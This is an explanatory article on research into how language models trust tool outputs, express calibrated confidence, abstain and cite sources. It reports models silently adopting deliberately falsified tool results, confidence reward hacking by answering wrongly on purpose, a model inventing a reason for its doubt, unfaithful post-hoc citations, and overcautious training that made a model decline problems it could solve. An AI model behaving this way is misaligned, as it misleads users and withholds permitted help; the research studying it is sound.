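| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97% | 91% | 89% |

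Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that shares words with the question. The act of searching may itself make the model more confident.

But confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. On Natural Questions, the search-trained model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 53 percentage points. If the model without tools was about as confident when right as when wrong, its gap was about 72 points. So searching may have improved overall calibration on that test, because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. The same calculation for HotpotQA gives 67 points without search and 70 with it, which is no improvement.

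The benefit of code is clearer, since the trained model became more accurate and less confident when wrong. But it was still 87% confident about its wrong answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where it got only 18% of the questions right. The explanation also needs a better test, because the search questions covered general knowledge and the code questions covered mathematics. Researchers could give a model questions that either tool can answer, such as the number of days between two historical dates, and see whether the difference remains.

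Search sometimes improves calibration, as it did on general questions in an earlier study by Lacombe and colleagues, cited in *TimeSeek* (2026). In *TimeSeek*'s own forecasting tests, search helped with economics and sport, but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. A possible explanation, according to *TimeSeek*, is that public web pages contain more of the relevant information on some subjects than on others.

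### Learning from programs

Reinforcement learning with code follows nearly the same steps as learning to search. The model writes a program partway through its reasoning, an interpreter runs it, and the software inserts the output or error message into the text. The model can then correct the program or its answer. In the mathematics experiments, the model was rewarded for matching a known answer, so the program's output helped the model earn the reward but did not determine the reward.

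When a model is trained to write software, its reward can come from running the code. A developer writes a set of tests, and the model is rewarded if its program passes them. This reward doesn't depend on whether a person finds the program convincing, but it is only as good as the tests. If the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass.

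### When the tool is wrong

Even a result that doesn't depend on anyone's word reaches the model as text, which the model must accept or reject. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this by secretly changing tool outputs. They rewrote search results to give a plausible false answer, and multiplied or divided the numbers that programs printed, sometimes also reversing the sign.

On average, the 14 models gave the false search answer 68% of the time and the false calculation 36% of the time. Some of this trust in search is reasonable, because a model's memory can be outdated. But many models abandoned facts that don't change. Without searching, all 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

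Trust in the false calculations is harder to justify. Models from the GPT family solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but adopted the false output on about half or more of the problems they could solve. The researchers had altered every number the interpreter printed, so the models could have discovered the fault by having it compute 2 + 2. They could have used the known answer to check the interpreter's accuracy, as children could use the names of familiar objects to judge informants' accuracy in Pasquini's experiments.

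The models sometimes detected a problem. Nearly all of them ran more programs when the output was false. Before giving the false number, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct number in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tests, however, models warned the user in only about 4% of answers containing the false result. If a model internally represented its own number as correct, giving the tool's number was dishonest as well as wrong. But it may have treated the interpreter as more reliable than its own arithmetic, which is normally a good assumption. Even then, an honest answer would have included the disagreement.

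Six models adopted 40% of the false calculations that came from the interpreter, but only 2% when the same false numbers came from a user's message. The two versions also differed in other ways, including which tools the model could use, so the source label may not explain the whole gap. Still, this looks like selective trust based on the kind of source, rather than on how well that particular source has been working.

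When told to verify conflicting results by using their tools again, the six models adopted 30% of false calculations instead of 40%, and 70% of false search answers instead of 75%. The instruction barely affected their accuracy when the tools worked properly.

### Proof checkers

Claims can be checked most reliably in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a fixed set of rules. For example, one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and showing that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). The checker will reject any attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, however persuasive the argument sounds.

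A model can learn from a proof checker without any worked answers. It receives a formal statement and writes a proof, and the checker either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. The model can then revise a failed proof, and training rewards accepted ones. Fluent, confident writing can sway human raters, but it doesn't affect whether the checker accepts a proof.

When a proof checker can verify a claim, the informant's track record and the number of people who agree no longer matter. A proof from a notorious liar is as good as one from a great mathematician if the checker accepts it. The model also gets an unusually sound basis for confidence, because it can be almost certain of a theorem once its proof has passed. A failed attempt is much less informative, because the statement may be false or the model may just not have found the proof.

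A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem. This convention is harmless to people who know it, but others could misread a correctly proved result.

A proof checker can't settle most questions. Canberra is the capital of Australia because people chose it, and a model can learn this only from records that people made. A program can confirm that a population divided by an area gives the stated density, but it can't count the population. Calculation also can't show whether a drug works, what a minister said in private or who will win an election. Someone has to observe these things, and a model without its own instruments depends on that person's report, much as a five-year-old depends on what others say about the age of the universe.

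Many questions combine both kinds of claim. Yang, Song and colleagues gave six models tasks in which they had to look up a fact or get it from another model, then use it in a calculation. The models completed more than 98% of the tasks with accurate tools, but between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results. A perfect calculator would have prevented the false calculations, but the models could still have started with a false fact.

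### Would falsehoods in training teach models to check?

Orticio's experiments suggest that exposure to recognisable falsehoods can make learners check claims more. Several teams have trained language models on falsehoods, but most taught the models something other than checking.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,611 false claims paired with corrections, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary questions and answers. Afterwards, the models rejected 76% of a new set of false claims, up from 46%. Their average score on TruthfulQA also rose from 40% to 52.5%. When the team used only health claims in training, the model rejected 84% of false health claims and 62% of false political ones, so the training carried over in part to another subject.

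This trains models to reject claims, whereas the zorpie game led children to investigate them. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that had learned to reject all claims, true or false, would also have done well on it. The higher TruthfulQA scores count against that explanation, but Raza and colleagues warn that models may refuse reasonable requests, and they leave that problem to later work.

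Yang, Song and colleagues trained models on false search results more directly. In one method, they showed each model pairs of responses to the same false result and trained it to prefer the response that did not accept the result. Adoption of false answers fell in all three models, but only by one to five percentage points. They also used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers whether the search results were true or false. This reduced adoption of false answers in one model and increased it in the other two.

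*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to mark each search result as useful or not, and rewards it for agreeing with an outside verifier. This could teach a model to ignore misleading results, but it also makes the model dependent on the verifier's judgement, including its mistakes.

*EchoSpec* is the closest of these to the zorpie game, because the model could search further and find out that a planted claim was false. In some versions of the training collection, the added pages stated a false answer. In others, they stated the true answer in the same words, so the model couldn't tell from the writing which pages to trust. The researchers also deleted the evidence from some versions, where the right response was to decline to answer.

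The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model solved questions with hints about which articles to look up. The researchers removed the hints from its successful attempts and fine-tuned the smaller model on them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gave the smaller model one point for a right answer if it had found the true passage, and only a quarter of a point if it hadn't. It also gave a bonus for finding the passage, whatever the model then answered. Declining to answer a question that had an answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost *λ* points. If the model has found the passage and has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

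*p* − (1 − *p*)*λ*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The researchers set *λ* at 0.1, which discourages guessing only very slightly, since answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above about 9%.

With eight false pages in the collection, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model originally followed the false claim on 59% of the questions it could otherwise answer. After both stages of training, this fell to 29%, and the share of questions on which the model found the true passage rose from 7% to 26%. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers left the model following false claims 69% of the time, perhaps because it had rarely searched past the false pages, so training had little good behaviour to reward.

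Even the fully trained model was right only 17% of the time with eight false pages present. It declined to answer 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and 28% when the evidence was there, so it was still poor at recognising when it lacked an answer. Because the training combined falsehoods with demonstrations and new rewards, it isn't clear how much the falsehoods contributed. Training another copy with the same demonstrations and rewards, but without the false pages, would help to show this.

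A model trained this way may simply learn to search more. The children were more flexible, checking a lot after hearing falsehoods and very little after hearing only truths. To test a model for the same ability, researchers could show it a page of search results about animals, varying the share of obviously false results from none to 80%, and then ask it to verify a claim about an unfamiliar subject. A model that behaved like the children in Orticio's study would consult more evidence after seeing pages with more false results, but would still accept the new claim if the evidence supported it.

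## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

When a language model settles on an answer after reading conflicting documents and gives it to a user, it becomes an informant itself. The user often can't check the answer and hasn't seen how the model did on similar questions, so the confidence the model expresses may be the best available clue to whether it is right.

Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, tested 84 children and found that those of school age expected confident informants to be knowledgeable, while preschoolers did not. In a second study, 87 children aged three to eight met informants whose confidence conflicted with their accuracy, and the children went by accuracy when judging who was knowledgeable. The older children apparently relied on confidence only when they had no track record to go by. This is reasonable with people,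 who usually have some idea of what they know, but it is reasonable with a language model only if training has tied the model's expressed confidence to its chance of being right.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which this tie was missing. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

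Pretraining makes some errors of this kind hard to avoid, because a model can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the article's analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model can lack a fact and still represent how uncertain it is. GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards.

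According to the article, tests that reward guessing are also to blame. Of the ten popular tests it covers, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the article prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect this many points from answering:

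*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. The best threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong crossword answer. If each question includes the threshold, one model can serve both uses.

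### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the simplest version of this rule. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so answering had the higher expected reward when the model's confidence was above 50%. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a reward that scored "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The table shows the average results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on four tests of factual knowledge, in which the model was given retrieved documents to read.

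| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| "I don't know" scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" scored as neutral | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the neutral score, the share of right answers fell by about 8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell by 29. The model output "I don't know" 84.5% of the time on a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer.

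A model can also learn to hedge too much. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for "I don't know", the model declined to answer 33.7% of the questions on one test, up from 24.0%. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1. If the two training runs were otherwise alike, the model would have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly. This roughly matches the threshold rule. With half a point for declining, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% confident, so it should newly decline questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

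The rule predicted less accurately in the other direction. Subtracting half a point for "I don't know" lowers the threshold to 25%, so the model should correctly answer 25% to 50% of the extra questions it attempts. The figures imply that it correctly answered only about 13% of them.

An older method produced far worse hedging. It fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model declined 91% of school mathematics problems in a test set, although it had solved 83% of them before the training. The model trained with the neutral score declined under 3% and solved 85%. Fine-tuning on fixed examples seems to have taught the first model a habit of declining, whereas the second model's reward also trained it to answer when it could.

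*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the reward for declining depend on the question, to try to keep models that search for information from becoming overcautious. Leaving aside some adjustments, if a model gets a question right 80% of the time, declining earns 0.2 and an attempt earns 0.8 on average. If it gets a question right 10% of the time, declining earns 0.9. This keeps the threshold for answering at 50% but widens the gap between the two rewards on very easy and very hard questions.

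### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty trains a model for one threshold, so researchers have tried varying the penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on questions that each stated a random threshold, and set the penalty for errors to match. After training, the model declined to answer equally often at every threshold.

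He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a detail of the training method. The usual method compares each attempt at a question with the average score for a group of attempts, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Suppose that two of eight attempts are wrong and the other six are "I don't know". The wrong attempts score 0.75 below the average with a penalty of 1, and 6.75 below it with a penalty of 9. The standard deviation is also nine times larger with the higher penalty, so dividing by it gives −1.73 in both cases. The model therefore gets the same correction whether the question required 50% or 90% confidence. The size of the penalty affects the correction only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and these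 were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division, which let the largest penalties dominate training. To counter this, they shrank all the rewards at high thresholds, and shrank them more as training went on. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

With these changes, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident. At the 90% threshold, about 19% of its answers were wrong, nearly twice the 10% that threshold allows.

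### Rewarding a stated number

A refusal reveals only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state their confidence as a number, using this reward:

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting.

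Take a model that has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it claims certainty, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of only 0.20. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the score. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

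The reward for being right is essential because, with the squared penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried the penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero.

Even with a reward for correctness, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose if that reward is too small relative to the squared penalty. Suppose the penalty counts double. A model with a 25% chance of being right then averages −0.125 points for its best attempt with accurate confidence, but zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They work out which rewards prevent it and show that it can happen on realistic questions under other rewards. They also designed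 rewards that prevent it while penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended toward the error that was penalized less.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack evidence. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The table gives this average gap in percentage points.

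| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time, so its gap on HotpotQA was its error rate. The calibration reward almost eliminated the gap there, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the six other tests, it cut the gap by more than half, to 21 points, which is still large. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, the calibration reward cut the gap from 26 points to 10 on mathematics and from 49 to 25 on other subjects.

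Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the calibration reward had a gap of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

*CalibraRL* (2026) measures confidence as the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of its response, instead of asking the model for a number. Damani and colleagues tried a similar measure on the final answers of the ordinary model and found a gap of 36 points, barely smaller than the gap for its stated confidence. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives the words of that answer a high probability by the time it writes them.

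Another option is to train confidence separately from answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that this can produce the right average confidence for each question without changing how the model answers. But the guarantee covers only the average. When asked for Australia's capital, a model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time would satisfy it by stating 70% confidence with either answer.

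### Good averages, bad subjects

The average gap across Damani's six other tests doesn't show that the calibrated model made large errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the model was right 12% of the time, with a gap of 34 points. On CommonsenseQA, which tests common sense, it was right 91% of the time, with a gap of 30 points. These figures imply that it was far too confident on SimpleQA, at roughly 46%, and not nearly confident enough on CommonsenseQA, at roughly 61%.

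The model would average about 54% confidence and about 52% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. A developer who looked only at those two numbers would think the model well calibrated, but its stated confidence would badly mislead a user who asked mainly about obscure facts.

A small gap can also be misleading. The ordinary model's gap on CommonsenseQA was only 9 points, because it was always sure and the questions happened to be easy. Damani and colleagues point out that this reflects luck rather than any sense of its own uncertainty. A better check is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the ordinary model's confidence was no better than a coin toss at telling which was right. The calibrated model's confidence favoured the right one about 68% of the time on the six other tests.

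The calibrated model could also contradict itself. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its confidence in incompatible answers from repeated attempts at the same question often added up to more than 100%. If a model is 70% confident in one attempt that Australia's capital is Canberra and 60% confident in another that it is Sydney, at least one of those numbers is too high.

### Sure until someone disagrees

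Confidence measured in one setting may not last in another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. A common measure treats agreement between attempts as a sign of confidence, and by that measure the model was completely sure of these answers. When the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy on the same questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on Palis.

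Xu and colleagues suspected that the model held some facts in isolation and others as part of a wider body of knowledge. They therefore also asked it related questions, about eight for each fact. They then calculated a score by multiplying the share of attempts in which the model got the original question right by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. If a model always gets the original question right, but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6.

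The score predicted which answers would stay correct under interference. In tests with milder interference, the same model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. For a version that reasons before answering, the corresponding drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points. Training designed to make answers less dependent on context made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile. But computing the score requires the correct answers to the related questions, so it is more useful to researchers testing a model than to a user asking a new question.

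A model can be right to change its answer when others disagree, since several independent informants can provide good evidence. But it's a problem if the model is as confident in the new answer as it was in the old one. Xu and colleagues mainly measured changes in answers, not stated confidence, so those measures don't show whether a model with Damani's training would at least become less sure. Repeating their experiment with such a model would answer this and complement the evidence that search and code can shift a model's confidence in opposite directions.

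### Calibrated but not necessarily honest

One of Damani's examples shows how little good calibration can reveal about a particular answer. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the ordinary model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The calibrated model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence. This was a clear improvement, but the model explained its doubt by writing that the Oceanography Society's website had no information about the winner. It had invented this reason, since it had no access to the website.

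The calibration reward compares the model's stated confidence with the facts, not with its internal state. Suppose a model gets a quarter of all questions about obscure prizes right. Saying 25% every time would be calibrated and could earn a good score, but it would not be honest on a question where the model's internal state strongly favoured one name.

Damani and colleagues also looked inside the ordinary model for a signal of whether its answers were correct. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the final layer. On HotpotQA, the probe rated a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 69% for the calibrated model's stated confidence. So the ordinary model's final layer doesn't seem to have contained a good estimate that went unreported, though a more complex probe or a different layer might have revealed one.

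*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained models on internal signals more directly. The researchers had a model write ten passages about each of many subjects and split the passages into individual claims. A probe then used the model's activations to predict which claims were true. The researchers joined those claims into new passages and fine-tuned the model on them. The table shows the share of claims supported by reference documents when a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote about new subjects.

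| Fine-tuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Reference documents | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| The model's own claims, checked against the documents | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| The model's own claims, chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The model became more truthful when it trained on its own claims than when it trained on the reference documents, although the documents were more accurate. This is probably because training a model to state true but unfamiliar facts also teaches it to make claims its existing knowledge doesn't support.

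Part of the improvement over the original model may come from saying less. The biographies shrank from about 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and the model refused to write 29% of them. But the model trained on reference documents wrote biographies of about the same length and refused nearly as often, so saying less doesn't explain the difference between the two trained models.

This method brings what a model says closer to what it internally represents, which the calibration reward doesn't directly do. However, the researchers trained the probe on claims that another program had labelled by checking them against the reference documents. The probe therefore learned which internal patterns go with claims the documents support, and these may differ from the patterns that make the model treat a claim as true. If the model had learned a popular myth, the probe might correctly reject it while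 the model still relied on it when answering other questions.

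## Does naming its sources make a model more honest?

People who doubt a claim often ask "How do you know?" Gopnik and Graf reported in 1988 that preschoolers often can't answer this because they remember a fact but forget how they learned it. In *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues (2021) tested whether children remember sources better when someone disagrees with them. In an original experiment and two replications, 100 three- and four-year-olds found out what was in a box, either by looking inside or because an experimenter told them. A puppet cat then asked what was in the box, agreed or disagreed with the child, and asked how the child knew, then whether the child had seen the object or heard about it.

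Every child named the object correctly every time. When they had to choose between the two possible sources, four-year-olds picked the right one almost 80% of the time, but three-year-olds only 53%, which is about chance.

Disagreement helped the four-year-olds with the open question, but not the three-year-olds. The four-year-olds gave the right source 69% of the time after disagreement and 59% after agreement in the first experiment, and 66% and 56% in the second. Neither result is very strong alone, but chance is unlikely to explain the two together. The four-year-olds named a source about equally often either way, so disagreement seems to have made them more careful about which one they named.

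Forgetting a source makes it harder to correct a mistake. Suppose two friends each tell a child a fact about whales, and she later discovers that one of them makes things up. She can drop just that friend's fact if she remembers who said what, but otherwise she has to keep both, drop both or check both. Schütte's five-year-olds must have kept some link between each woman and the object she called a "Mido", because they favoured the reliable woman's object even when neither woman was there.

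Children can sometimes use a source without being able to report it. Mahr and colleagues describe experiments by Whitcombe and Robinson in which many children revised their beliefs sensibly without being able to say how they had acquired them. Mahr and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people store most beliefs without a source and work out later where a belief probably came from.

### Three ways to name a source

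Most search assistants cite retrieved documents by adding a link or number to their sentences. The model reads the documents before it answers, so they can shape the answer. But the citation usually comes after the sentence, so it may accurately record what the model used or only be a plausible guess.

A model can also learn to name the document in which it learned a fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the surnames of the people in it. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the documents and name the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

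Putting the identifier only at the start or end of each document worked badly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to particular facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly.

Real documents are harder to cite correctly. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, using titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to the end of each passage, 2.4% of the model's citations for questions about scientific papers named the right paper. They then generated extra training text, about seven times as long as the original. It included questions about named documents and passages that combined facts from several documents, citing each one. Adding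 this text raised the figure to 32.6%.

The extra text seems to have taught the model to connect individual facts with documents. In a test on the invented documents, repeating them more often during training helped the model name a document it could read in full, which it did 75% of the time, up from 27%. But it named the source of its own answers only 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. With the extra text, it succeeded 95% of the time on the first task and 54% on the second. Showing a model web addresses during pretraining, as Gao's team did, doesn't teach it to cite.

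These models write the identifier after the answer, so the identifier can't help produce the answer, although the training may change how the model stores the fact. It would also be useful to test whether such a model becomes less sure of the facts it attributes to a training document after being told that the document was unreliable.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works outside the model. After a model from the Allen Institute for AI answers, the system searches the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for word-for-word matches. It keeps long matches that contain uncommon words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds and does not change the answer.

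A match shows only that the model could have learned the wording from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes of the answer, evidence for it or citations. Exact matching can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in a test of *OLMoTrace* on computer code. When the researchers changed the names in longer pieces of code, the true source often no longer ranked first.

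### Moving a citation with four words

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the model actually used the document to produce it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this without using the retrieved documents, then cite any of them that supports it. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

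Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could make a model change its citation. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

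They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
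| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training the agents to give right answers did not detectably make their citations more faithful, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The agents had learned to run their own searches, so they might behave differently when they can choose what to read.

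A citation that moves may still be faithful, because the altered passage contains part of the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test also misses answers that the model wrote from memory if the citation didn't move. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

Simple word matching probably explains some of the movement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal workings of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on cues such as matching names.

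### How often the cited page supports the claim

Someone checking an answer first needs to know whether the cited page exists and supports the claim. Earlier research cited in *BizSage* (2026) found that models working without search invented 14% to 95% of their references. Search assistants rarely invent references now, but the pages they cite often don't support their claims.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. The researchers checked whether each link worked, then had another model judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for five of the models.

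| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a quick look wouldn't have revealed the decline.

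This audit is strict because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have cited the source for only some of them. Onweller and colleagues also call the last check factual accuracy, but a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it.

Biomedical citations show a similar pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. Only 37% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, and 47% supported part of it. The rest were the wrong papers (16% according to one judging model and 11% according to another). The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some support in the full texts.

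In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 171,000 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran controlled tests on models from the same companies. Only 1% to 2% of the links were invented. Depending on the system, 30% to 46% of claims had support from the citation directly after them. These figures are lower than most of Onweller's partly because they include claims with no citation. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from pages the model found but did not cite, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in anything it found.

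An error can be harder to trace when several models work together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system in which one model does the research and another writes the report. In one case, the research model cited a real document about pension funds for figures the document didn't support. The writing model copied the figures and citation into the report. Because the report matched the notes, comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

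### Which sites get cited

Assistants also differ in their sources. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but did not appear at all in Claude's. The ten most common sites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarizes a separate study in which Yang analyzed more than 366,000 citations and found that systems from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google each favored different sources, but that their citations were concentrated in some of the same ways.

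The models then tended to cite the more popular sites among their results. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but the ranking they used measures popularity, which is a poor substitute for a track record.

Checking citations won't reveal this kind of bias, because readers can't see which pages the search left out. Two people could ask different assistants the same question and get different answers, each with accurate citations, if the search engines returned different pages.

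### When the sources disagree

Even when a model finds pages on both sides of a question, it may mention only one side. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure this. They split an answer into separate claims and have a model label every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. The second measures how strong the opposition is. For each claim it is

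contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and the researchers average this over all the claims. With three documents in support and one against, a claim scores 0.25. Lower scores are better on both measures.

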